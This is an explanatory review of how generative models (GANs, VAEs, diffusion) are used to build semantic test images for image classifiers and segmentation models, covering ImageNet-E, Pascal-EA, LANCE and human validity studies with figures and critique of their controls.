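Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, used CLIP to avoid collecting half a million ratings for every new question. A user types in an attribute, such as eyeglasses. The program subtracts CLIP's vector for "a face" from its vector for "a face with eyeglasses" and converts the difference into a direction in StyleGAN's code. It then searches for a combination of edits along such directions that reverses a classifier's answer. One term in the search keeps the picture's structure close to the original, and another penalises any change in the attribute under test, as measured by CLIP. In a test of an eyeglasses detector, the search may therefore thicken the eyebrows but should not add or remove glasses.

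Luo and colleagues checked the method on classifiers with a known flaw. They trained one to judge age from 20,200 portraits in which almost all the young people had a fringe and almost none of the others did. The method correctly ranked the fringe as the most influential attribute.

The method's weakness is its heavy reliance on CLIP, which supplies the directions for the edits and is used to keep the label unchanged. The team also used CLIP to check that each edit changed mainly the intended attribute. A small study with 34 people gives more independent evidence. Their answers agreed that the edited picture kept its label 91 to 94 percent of the time for human faces and 88 to 90 percent for cats and dogs, so up to 12 percent of answers disputed the label even with these safeguards.

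### Moving the code and changing a named concept

Many test generators do not use named attributes at all. They add random numbers to the code and keep whatever causes an error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared this with a change of named concepts inside the same generator. A latent perturbation adds a vector $\delta$ of limited length to the code:

$$\tilde z=z+\delta,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon .$$

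For the other kind of change, they inserted an extra stage halfway through the GAN. This stage converts the unfinished image into a list of concepts, each with one number for "present" and one for "absent", and then converts the list back so that the GAN can finish the image. To change a concept, they swap its two numbers, so that $(c^+,c^-)$ becomes $(c^-,c^+)$. The strength of the perturbation is the number of concepts changed this way.

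The size of a latent perturbation can be measured exactly, but it doesn't determine what changes in the image. With the same $\epsilon$, a bird might turn its head, change colour or stay almost as it was. Swapping a named concept, such as wing colour, specifies the intended change, but the number of swaps is a poor guide to how much of the picture changes. A swap may also alter more than the named concept, because the GAN may still draw the features that usually go with the new colour.

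Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of change to test concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts. On pictures of birds, such a model changed its prediction more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 at every strength tested, but only the difference at five swapped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a second dataset with ten broad classes, both models' predictions almost never changed.

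These figures count changed answers, which are not necessarily errors. The study used the answer that both models gave to the unedited picture as the reference label. But bird species differ in the kind of markings that a concept swap alters, and the generator had only 15 concepts for the birds. After five swaps, the picture may show a different species, and a model that changes its answer may be right. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell which changed answers are errors.

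### Valid images and preserved labels

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge images from five test generators. They treated validity and label preservation separately. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task's list. It preserves its label if the person's label matches the one the test expects. If a generator turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 1, the image is valid, but the expected label, 5, is wrong.

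Two of the tools change pixels directly. DeepXplore adds patches or alters the brightness, and DLFuzz adds slight noise. Two others use a generative model. Feature Perturbations disturbs the output of a GAN's early layers. Sinvad adds random values to individual numbers in the code from which its model generates an image. It uses BigGAN for ImageNet and a variational autoencoder (VAE) for digits. A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. The fifth tool, DeepJanus, converts a digit into a line drawing and bends the lines.

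Each tool made 100 pictures from handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 100 from photographed house numbers (SVHN). All except DeepJanus, which cannot handle ImageNet, also made 20 from ImageNet. For every picture, the tested classifier had given an answer that differed from the label, which was always "5" for digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two of the study's 220 participants judged each picture, and Riccio and Tonella left out the pictures on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "invalid" is the percentage of the remaining pictures that people rejected, and "changed" is the percentage of valid pictures that no longer showed the expected class.

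| | MNIST: invalid | MNIST: changed | SVHN: invalid | SVHN: changed | ImageNet: invalid | ImageNet: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 19 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| DLFuzz | 0 | 1 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Sinvad | 0 | 42 | 10 | 91 | 40 | 17 |
| Feature Perturbations | 1 | 46 | 19 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepJanus | 0 | 7 | 39 | 91 | – | – |

On handwritten digits, almost all the pictures from the tools with generative models were valid, but over 40 percent no longer showed the original digit. With Sinvad on house numbers, people agreed about the validity of 74 pictures and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5. Feature Perturbations had perfect results on ImageNet for both validity and keeping the label, though 20 pictures of pizza are little evidence about a dataset with 1,000 classes. Riccio and Tonella suggest that it did well because it keeps the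 values inside the GAN within the range seen during training, which Sinvad does not do.

The figures for house numbers also need some caution. The slight noise that DLFuzz adds should rarely turn one digit into another, yet people read a different digit in half of its valid pictures. SVHN pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and often include part of a neighbouring digit. The two people agreed about validity on only 68 to 76 percent of these pictures. Some of the "changed" labels may come from photographs that were hard to read before they were altered. Measuring how many would require people's answers on the unaltered photographs.

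The search also raises the share of pictures with changed labels, because it keeps only those on which the classifier disagrees with the label. In an invented example, a generator makes 10,000 digits and accidentally turns 100 of them into other digits, and the classifier reads 99 percent of all the pictures correctly. It misreads 99 of the 9,900 unchanged digits. It also correctly reads 99 of the 100 changed ones, which the test counts as failures too. About half of the reported failures are therefore false, although the generator changed only 1 percent of the digits. The problem grows as classifiers improve, because there are fewer real errors to find. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella reported that the failures found for a better classifier were more likely to be invalid.

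### Why an automatic validator misses a changed label

Having people check every picture is slow, so researchers have built automatic validators. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test. The VAE compresses and rebuilds each new picture, and does this less accurately for images unlike those it was trained on. The validator therefore rejects a picture when the rebuilt copy differs too much from the original.

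This procedure cannot detect a changed label because the validator computes its score from the picture alone. A clean 1 gets the same score whether it is labelled "1" or "5", and it passes because the training data contain plenty of clean 1s. Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers, including the many that no longer showed a 5. When a generative model and a validator are trained on the same images, the generated pictures tend to resemble what the validator scores as normal, so they pass easily.

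The validators also misjudged validity itself. On ImageNet they accepted every picture, including four from Sinvad that people had rejected as showing no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that a VAE learns to rebuild almost any combination of small visual features, even one that makes no sense as a whole.

On simpler data the validators were often too strict. DeepXplore leaves some grey in the background of its handwritten digits, while the original backgrounds are all black. People accepted 81 percent of these pictures, but each validator passed only 35 percent. DeepJanus redraws house numbers in black and white, and people accepted 61 percent of the results while the validators passed at most 1 percent. Agreement with people averaged 78 percent across both validators and all three datasets, which obscures these large disagreements. A filter built on CLIP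 does take the label into account, but, as described earlier, it discards many valid images.

### GANs, VAEs and diffusion models in the same search

The tools in that study differ in both how they search and how they generate images, so the table cannot show which kind of generator is best. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on MNIST, SVHN, two ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

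The search starts from a code whose picture the classifier gets right, and makes 25 slightly different copies of it. It then draws all 25 pictures and scores each by how close the classifier is to a wrong answer:

$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\ne\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$. A classifier that gives 0.6 to "5" and 0.3 to "3" has a fitness of 0.3, and a negative value means that it now prefers another class. The program keeps the ten codes with the lowest values, recombines them in pairs, adds fresh random noise, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds. This is the unnamed kind of change, $z+\delta$. Nothing in the score depends on what the picture shows to a person.

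Maryam and colleagues ran 100 starting codes for each generator and task, with a smaller and a larger initial step. 364 people judged the resulting pictures, again with two people per picture. The next table shows the percentages for the larger step. "Not confirmed" is the share of all misclassified pictures that at least one of the two people did not accept as valid. It includes pictures on which they disagreed, so it is not comparable with the "invalid" figures from Riccio and Tonella. "Changed" is again a share of the valid pictures.

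| | VAE: not confirmed | VAE: changed | GAN: not confirmed | GAN: changed | Diffusion: not confirmed | Diffusion: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 51 | 30 | 37 | 60 | 66 |
| SVHN | 61 | 69 | 64 | 50 | 77 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 67 | 68 | 77 | 38 | 31 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 0 | 36 | 16 | 68 | 6 | 44 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 20 | 25 | 13 | 49 | 0 | 14 |

Across all tasks and generators, the search with the larger step produced 1,104 supposed failures, and people confirmed 363 of them (33 percent) as valid pictures of the expected class. With the smaller step, they confirmed 271 of 715 (38 percent). A tester who counted every misclassified picture would have reported about three times as many failures as people confirmed.

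The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10, where it produced 37 confirmed failures, compared with five from the GAN and four from the VAE. It did worst on both kinds of digit, perhaps because Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on large colour pictures and had to adapt to small, plain ones. The VAE's good percentages on ImageNet are based on very few pictures, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas to begin with.

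The diffusion model's prompt named the class throughout, but this did not reliably keep the object in the picture, and 44 percent of the model's valid teddy bears became something else. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, may have contributed. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting pictures but only 1.4 during the search, so the prompt had less influence while the search was pushing the picture away from its class.

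The diffusion model was also much slower, taking almost two seconds to generate an ImageNet image, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the GAN. In a search that used all 250 rounds, generating the images would take over three hours with the diffusion model and about two minutes with the GAN, although most searches on ImageNet ended much sooner.

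## ImageNet-E: editing the background and the object separately

ImageNet-E, a test set from 2023, keeps the labelled object's own pixels and uses a diffusion model to redraw only what surrounds them. In the searches described above, the generator redrew the whole picture, and the object often turned into something else. Li and colleagues used ImageNet-E to measure how much a classifier's accuracy depends on an object's background, size, position and direction.

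An earlier test set, ImageNet-9, changed backgrounds by removing objects along rectangular boxes and pasting other backgrounds into the gaps. Li and colleagues point out that this left obvious artifacts. A classifier that fails on such a picture may be reacting to the artifacts rather than the new background. The FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs was 34.99 for ImageNet-9 and 15.57 for ImageNet-E's pictures with swapped backgrounds, but the two sets cover different classes, so the artifacts may not explain the whole difference.

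### From a mask to an edited photograph

The object masks come from ImageNet-S, which marks the object's pixels in part of ImageNet. To change a background, the program adds noise to the photograph up to step 50 of the diffusion process, well short of pure noise, so that the new background still resembles the old one. It then removes the noise step by step, putting the real object back each time with the blending formula given earlier.

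The program also steers the background towards more or less complexity, which it measures with a Fourier transform. This writes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. The complexity score adds up their strengths:

$$C(x)=\sum_k\lvert\mathcal F(x)_k\rvert .$$

Suppose one background consists of a single wave of strength 10, and another of four waves of strength 5 each. The sum of the squared strengths is 100 for both, but $C$ is 10 for the first and 20 for the second. A tangle of branches therefore tends to have a higher $C$ than open water. $C$ also rises with contrast, so contrast is a possible confound. Li and colleagues counted all the waves because the diffusion model added noise instead of texture when they counted only the finest ones.

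An ordinary denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\Sigma_\theta$. The program shifts that mean in the direction that raises the complexity of $\hat x_0$, the current estimate of the finished picture:

$$x^{\text{background}}_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t)+\lambda\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla C(\hat x_0),\ \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big).$$

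The number $\lambda$ sets the severity of the shift. The background becomes more complex at $\lambda=20$ and simpler at $\lambda=-20$. At $\lambda=0$ there is no shift, so the image is only reconstructed and serves as a control.

Shrinking an object requires a background without it, so an inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of a picture, first erases the object. The program then rescales the object and its mask, adds noise to the empty background up to step 25, and blends the smaller object in while removing the noise. In the team's comparison, pictures made this way had an FID of 32.59, compared with 50.64 when the program simply pasted the resized object into place.

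The full set has eleven versions of each of 4,352 photographs from 373 classes, or 47,872 pictures in total. Five versions concern the background: the reconstruction, a simpler background, a more complex one, one designed to mislead a classifier, and one from another ImageNet photograph. Four versions change the object's size, one changes its position, and one changes its direction. All the classes are animals, because animals usually appear in nature without messy surroundings and because the diffusion model drew people badly.

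### Two background changes, both harmful

ResNet-50 classified 92.69 percent of the source photographs correctly, compared with about 76 percent of the ImageNet validation set, so these photographs are unusually easy to classify. Its accuracy dropped by 1.97 points on the reconstructions and by 13.35 points on the images with more complex backgrounds. Subtracting the reconstruction drop leaves 11.38 points.

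The 11.38-point drop may not be due to complexity alone, because simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy by 7.30 points, or 5.33 after subtraction, although Li and colleagues had expected them to make objects easier to recognise. Both edits may remove surroundings that helped the classifier, such as the water around a fish, and both may introduce artifacts that appear only when the program steers the background. If these effects are equally large for both edits, complexity itself accounts for $13.35-7.30=6.05$ points, about half of the drop.

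The table lists the accuracy drops of ResNet-50 and four other networks, all from 2022 or earlier. The last column is the drop on complex backgrounds minus the drop on simpler ones.

| | Reconstruction | Simpler background | More complex background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 6.05 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.87 | 7.77 | 8.40 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 3.11 |
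| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 1.11 |
| CLIP, no ImageNet training | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 3.72 |

For EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-B, making the background more complex adds only 0.63 and 1.11 points, respectively, to the accuracy drop caused by the simpler background. Someone who tested only the complex version would have attributed nearly all of the drop to complexity.

Each model needs its own reconstruction control. CLIP's total drop on complex backgrounds is larger than ResNet-50's, but reconstruction alone accounts for 4.88 points of it. After each model's reconstruction drop is subtracted, CLIP loses less than ResNet-50 (10.40 points versus 11.38). CLIP still loses more than ViT-B, a network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels, which loses 7.60.

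### Size, position and a mismatched control

The smallest objects fill 5 percent of the picture. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size for classifiers, such an object covers about as many pixels as a 50-by-50 square. ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 21.26 points on pictures with objects this small.

Subtracting the accuracy drop caused by reconstruction leaves 19.29 points, but the reconstruction is not a matching control for the size edit. It leaves the object where it was and denoises the background around it, whereas the size edit erases the object, generates the background behind it and resamples the object at a smaller size. A matching control would remove each object and put it back at its original size. The closest version in ImageNet-E makes the object as large as will fit, which lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.71 points. But the enlarged object covers most of the generated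 background that a shrunken one would leave visible, so this version may also miss much of the damage.

The position test starts from objects already at 5 percent, because a large object has little room to move. ResNet-50's drop of 26.46 points on this test therefore includes the effect of size, and moving the object adds only $26.46-21.26=5.20$ points. Some of the rotated examples also start from shrunken objects, so the 25.12-point drop for rotation may include a size effect.

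ResNet-50's overall score is a drop of 15.72 points, averaged over the ten edited versions and excluding the reconstruction. At least four of the ten involve shrinking the object, so the average gives size more weight than any other attribute.

A small drop in accuracy after reconstruction can show that denoising around an unmoved object does little harm overall. But the drop is a net figure, so the same 1.97 points could come from losing correct answers on about 2 percent of images, or from losing them on 6 percent and gaining them on 4 percent. The control also cannot detect a badly filled hole or an artifact that appears only when $\lambda$ is not zero.

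Li and colleagues also checked for a general shift in the images by recomputing a ResNet-50's internal normalisation on the test images, which usually improves accuracy on corrupted images. This left its accuracy on the complex backgrounds at 79.3 percent, which suggests that these images lack the kind of overall shift that noise produces. But the check could easily miss a local fault, such as a smudge where an animal used to be.

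ImageNet-E also has a larger version, with 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, for testing whether the results hold beyond animals. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped somewhat more on this version, by 16.48 points for edited backgrounds and 24.99 for the smallest objects. The largest networks did far better. On the original set, EfficientNet-L2, which was also trained on extra unlabelled pictures, lost 4.06 points for complex backgrounds and 5.01 for the smallest animals.

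### Backgrounds designed to mislead

For one version, the program replaces the complexity score with the error of a classifier $f$ on the correct label $y$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_f(y\mid x).$$

It then steers the background to lower $f$'s confidence in the correct class. ResNet-50, which was not used for steering, loses 29.92 points of accuracy on these images.

Changing the background this way is partly a semantic perturbation, since the background changes visibly and the animal does not, and partly an adversarial attack, since the program chooses the background for its effect on a classifier. That effect could come from a misleading object or from a pattern that means nothing to people, and the formula does not determine which. If the program draws a second animal, either animal would be a defensible label. The 29.92-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often ResNet-50 would fail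 in unfamiliar surroundings, but it does show that backgrounds made to mislead one classifier can mislead others.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues placed the animals on a leopard background, and ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 35.52 points. But "leopard" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier that answers "leopard" is not clearly wrong.

### Does robustness to noise carry over?

Li and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks such as ImageNet-C do not reflect robustness to changes in an object's attributes. Their main example is a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Its ImageNet-C error was 69.3, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.7, but its accuracy fell further on the smallest objects, by 24.23 points against 21.26. Judging by its ImageNet-C error, it is probably the network described earlier that trained on both stylized and ordinary photographs.

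The next table compares accuracy drops on ImageNet-E for ResNet-50s trained in different ways. AugMix mixes several altered copies of each picture, and adversarial training uses pictures with small changes designed to fool the network.

| | Ordinary | Stylized | AugMix | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source photographs (%) | 92.69 | 91.57 | 93.50 | 81.96 |
| Reconstruction | 1.97 | 2.23 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
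| Simpler background | 7.30 | 7.61 | 6.26 | 4.75 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 12.19 | 8.38 | 13.62 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.34 | 13.58 | 12.94 | 15.25 |
| Object at 5 percent of the picture | 21.26 | 24.23 | 21.42 | 25.51 |
| Average of ten edits | 15.72 | 16.98 | 14.70 | 18.99 |

Shrinking an animal blurs its outline and leaves fewer clues, so a network that has learned to ignore texture may be at a disadvantage. For example, the stylized network mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn, even though the texture was clearly a sea urchin's. Another ResNet-50 also trained on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, but it had to learn both the shape's label and the texture's. Its accuracy fell by 19.27 points on the smallest objects and 11.45 on complex backgrounds, less than the ordinary network's in both cases. This suggests that the stylized network struggled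 because it neglected texture, not because it trained on restyled pictures.

The evidence that the two kinds of robustness are fully separate is weaker. Stylized training reduced the drop on complex backgrounds by 1.16 points and hardly changed the drop on swapped backgrounds. By a rough calculation, the difference between two networks' drops on 4,352 pictures has a standard error of up to about one point, so the improvement on complex backgrounds could be chance, while the 2.97-point worsening on small objects is probably real. AugMix reduced the drop on complex backgrounds by almost five points but did not reduce the drop on the smallest objects.

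A training experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that the effects of background and object are not cleanly separate. They randomly swapped the backgrounds of 8,781 training photographs and retrained a ResNet-50. Average accuracy on ImageNet-E rose from 83.7 to 85.0 percent, and the ImageNet-C error fell from 68.6 to 65.8. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose, from 77.5 to 79.0 percent, so the network may have improved in general.

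The two measures diverge more for CLIP. Without ImageNet training, its ImageNet-C error was 43.1, far lower than that of any of these ResNet-50s, but its average drop on ImageNet-E was about 19 points. CLIP differs from the ResNet-50s in design and training data, so the comparison cannot show why the measures diverge. These results show only that a gain on ImageNet-C does not guarantee one on ImageNet-E. Determining how closely the two are related would require comparing many networks with similar accuracy on unaltered photographs.

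Adversarial training prepares a network for tailored attacks rather than pixel corruptions, so it provides little evidence about the latter. The adversarially trained network had a larger average drop in accuracy than the ordinary network, but its starting accuracy was almost 11 points lower. It lost less than the ordinary network on simpler backgrounds and about the same on complex ones. Its larger average drop came mainly from changes to the object's size, position and direction, and from backgrounds designed to mislead, where it lost 37.87 points.

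### Reusing segmentation labels: Pascal-EA and COCO-EA

A classifier's label stays valid after an edit as long as the picture still shows the animal. Semantic segmentation names the class of every pixel, so an edit that moves a cow's outline by a few pixels makes the old label wrong along the edge. Relabelling every edited picture would be expensive, so Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, developed edits that allow the existing labels to be reused. They applied these edits to two collections of labelled photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff, and called the results Pascal-EA and COCO-EA.

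To edit colour or material, one model describes the photograph in words and another changes the description, for example from "a white and red train" to "a white and blue train". The program finds the starting noise for the photograph by inversion and denoises it twice, once with each description. It copies internal features from the unedited version into the edited one, which helps preserve outlines.

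The word "blue" might still colour the platform beside the train. To prevent this, the program uses the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. Let $a_i$ be the edited words' share of the attention at position $i$, and $M$ the object's mask. The program adjusts the unfinished picture to reduce

$$\mathcal L=\Big(1-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}a_i\Big)^2 .$$

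$\mathcal L$ is 0.16 when 60 percent of the edited words' attention falls inside the mask, and zero when all of it does. The program also restores everything outside the mask at each step. Weather and style edits must change the whole picture, so they do not use this penalty. An add-on called ControlNet makes the diffusion model follow the original segmentation map.

To change an object's size or position, the program shrinks or moves the object and its label together. It then fills in only the area that the object no longer covers, whereas ImageNet-E's method first erases the whole object. Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on Pascal photographs, using a score, computed with a trained network, of how typical an image is. The scores of their edited pictures had a distribution that overlapped 92 to 93 percent with that of the originals, compared with 83 to 84 percent for ImageNet-E's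 method.

The team filtered the results with CLIP, then with a segmentation model, and finally by hand. The segmentation filter excludes a pixel from scoring if the model's error there is more than twice, or less than half, the class average. This can exclude a botched edge, but also a pixel that is hard only because the intended edit worked. Pascal-EA has 805 pictures for appearance and 848 for size and position, and COCO-EA has 2,879 and 3,034, respectively.

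The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over all classes. If a cow covers 100 pixels and a model marks 90 pixels as cow, 80 of them correctly, the intersection is 80 and the union is 110, so the score for the cow class is 73 percent. The table shows the average mIoU of 13 segmentation models published between 2017 and 2024.

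| | Original | Reconstruction | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-EA | 84.43 | 83.19 | 80.47 | 60.04 | 79.64 | 76.15 |
| COCO-EA | 44.58 | 43.89 | 41.92 | 39.15 | 37.47 | 35.59 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that changes of material lower performance the most, which holds on Pascal-EA but not on COCO-EA. Relative to the reconstructions, material changes lowered scores by 23.15 points on Pascal-EA. On COCO-EA they lowered scores by 4.74 points, less than changes of weather (6.42) or style (8.30).

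The material edits may also fail to preserve labels. The caption-rewriting instructions include "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example, and one of the resulting captions describes a wooden airplane model. A segmentation model that does not mark a carved cat as a cat has arguably made no mistake, but reusing the original label counts this as an error. The team also warns that changing an object to wood may turn it brown, which confounds material with colour.

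### Open-vocabulary models, CutOut and CutMix

An open-vocabulary segmentation model takes class names as text, so its user is not limited to a fixed list of classes. To compare such models with older ones, Yin and colleagues divided each model's average score on the edited pictures by its score on the reference pictures, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. For the appearance edits on Pascal-EA, the ratio was 0.90 to 0.94 for the five open-vocabulary models, 0.87 to 0.91 for closed-vocabulary transformers, and 0.81 to 0.86 for CNNs. The order was similar on COCO-EA.

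The advantage mostly disappeared for changes in size and position. On Pascal-EA, the open-vocabulary models scored 0.95 to 0.99 and the CNNs scored 0.95 to 0.97. On COCO-EA, the open-vocabulary models scored 0.90 to 0.92 and the CNNs scored 0.89 to 0.94. With much stronger shrinking, the open-vocabulary models kept slightly more of their score than a CNN on Pascal-EA, but slightly less on COCO-EA.

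Part of the open-vocabulary models' advantage on appearance edits may come from how the images were selected. CLIP helped decide which edited images to keep, and Yin and colleagues attribute these models' strength partly to CLIP-based components, so images that suit CLIP may also suit the models. The team also compares appearance edits with reconstructions, but size and position edits with the original photographs. The average loss at the stronger of the two main size settings on Pascal-EA was only 3.11 points, so even a small drop caused by the generator could be a meaningful part of it.

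The team also trained Mask2Former, a 2022 transformer, with two common ways of altering training pictures. CutOut blanks out random squares. CutMix replaces a rectangle with part of another picture and changes the labels to match. The table shows mIoU on Pascal-EA. The size and position columns cover only the object, so they are compared with the score for original objects.

| | Reconstruction | Material | Style | Original objects | Smaller (0.4) | Moved (0.4) |
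|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 87.52 | 61.52 | 79.09 | 77.11 | 71.92 | 72.04 |
| With CutOut | 89.56 | 48.47 | 75.68 | 76.82 | 72.44 | 71.61 |
| With CutMix | 90.64 | 52.42 | 77.51 | 77.56 | 74.66 | 74.47 |

With CutMix, moving an object lowered the score by 3.09 points instead of 5.07. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because CutMix shows the model partial objects in unusual places. CutOut had little effect on the drops from changing an object's size or position. Both methods raised the score on reconstructions but lowered it on changed materials, so the drop for material grew from 26.00 points to 38.22 with CutMix and 41.09 with CutOut. Training with a mixture of blur, fog and noise also lowered the score on changed materials, to 55.63, though it slightly raised the score on changed weather, from 85.30 to 86.21.

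## LANCE: changing one phrase of a caption at a time

ImageNet-E needs an object mask for every photograph and can test only the few properties built into it. Another method from 2023, *LANCE*, describes each photograph in words, changes a few of the words and redraws the picture to match. Viraj Prabhu and three colleagues at Georgia Tech designed it to find weaknesses nobody had thought to look for, such as a classifier's partial reliance on the breed of the dogs to recognise a dog sled.

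Suppose a photograph labelled "dog sled" shows huskies pulling a sled. A captioning model writes a description of at least 20 words, and a language model rewrites it with one element changed: the subject (huskies become schnauzers), an object, the background or weather, an adjective, or the image domain (a photo becomes a painting). The language model is LLaMA-7B, which the team fine-tuned on about 600 sample rewrites from GPT-3.5.

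The program discards a rewrite if the new wording is close in meaning to the label, because the edit might then alter the labelled object. It also discards near-synonyms of the old wording. When the team checked 500 rewrites by hand, 89 percent made the intended kind of change. The filter made few mistakes, but because it checks only words, it accepted a change from "typewriter" to "painting" for a photograph labelled "space bar", an edit that would probably remove the space bar.

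### Null-text inversion

The program inverts the photograph using DDIM, a version of the diffusion process that adds no fresh randomness, so its steps can run approximately backwards from picture to noise. Each backward step introduces a slight error. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) explain why these errors become serious when a caption steers the process in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*.

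At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the caption $C$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,C)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture in compressed form and $w$ is the guidance scale, normally 7.5. At that setting, each step multiplies any error in the difference by 7.5, and the reconstruction drifts from the photograph. At $w=1$ the drift is much smaller, but the caption has too little influence for useful editing.

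Mokady and colleagues therefore run the process twice. They first go from photograph to noise at $w=1$ and save every intermediate picture $z^*_t$. Then they remove the noise at $w=7.5$, adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt at each step so that the result stays close to the saved picture:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \big\lVert z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,C)\big\rVert^2,$$

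where $\bar z_t$ is the picture reached so far. The network and the caption stay unchanged, so one inversion can serve many edits. In the team's timing, 250 rounds of adjustment took about a minute. The technique is still in use: *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to edits controlled by style settings.

### Prompt-to-prompt editing

Even with the same starting noise, a new caption can change the whole picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, found that they could preserve the layout by copying the network's attention maps, the same kind of map that Yin and colleagues used to keep a new colour on its object. The network computes them as

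$$M=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

$Q$ contains a list of $d$ numbers for each position in the picture, and $K$ contains one for each word. A position and a word with similar lists get a high weight, and the softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1. The word "husky" has a high weight at the positions where a husky is forming.

The program removes the noise with both captions in parallel and copies the maps from the original version into the edited one. "Schnauzer" then affects the same part of the image that "husky" did, so a schnauzer should appear in the husky's place. The copying can stop partway because the early steps largely settle the composition. The rest of the scene may change if the copying stops too soon, but the old shape may persist if it continues to the end. In one of Hertz and colleagues' examples, an edit meant to replace a bicycle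 with a car still produced a bicycle.

*LANCE* copies these maps for 80 percent of its 50 steps. It also copies self-attention maps, which link different parts of the picture, but the best share of steps for this depends on the edit. Large changes, such as a new background or new weather, need less copying. The program tries six shares from 40 to 90 percent and uses CLIP to choose among the results.

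### Checking the direction of a change

The program uses CLIP's vectors to compare the change from the photograph $x$ to the edited picture $x'$ with the change from the old caption $c$ to the new one $c'$:

$$\phi=\cos\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x),\ E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks. The program keeps a picture if $\phi$ exceeds 0.2. (The paper prints the formula as one minus this cosine, but only the plain cosine makes sense of keeping the high values.) It also requires the two pictures to be similar overall and the edited picture to match the new caption better than the old one.

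A cosine threshold of 0.2 is lenient. At that value, the component of the picture's change perpendicular to the caption's change is nearly five times as long as the component parallel to it. Some of that mismatch comes from differences between CLIP's image and text vectors, but a picture can still pass with large unrequested changes. The formula also doesn't include the label.

### Results on Hard ImageNet

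The team tested LANCE on Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes, such as dog sled, seat belt and swimming cap, for which classifiers rely heavily on surroundings. Each class has 50 validation photographs, and LANCE produced 781 edited pictures. For comparison, the team also replaced a random word in each caption and edited the photograph in the same way. The table gives accuracy drops in points, and negative values are gains.

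| | Accuracy on originals (%) | Reconstruction | Random word | LANCE | Random word, top-5 | LANCE, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 0.2 | -0.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

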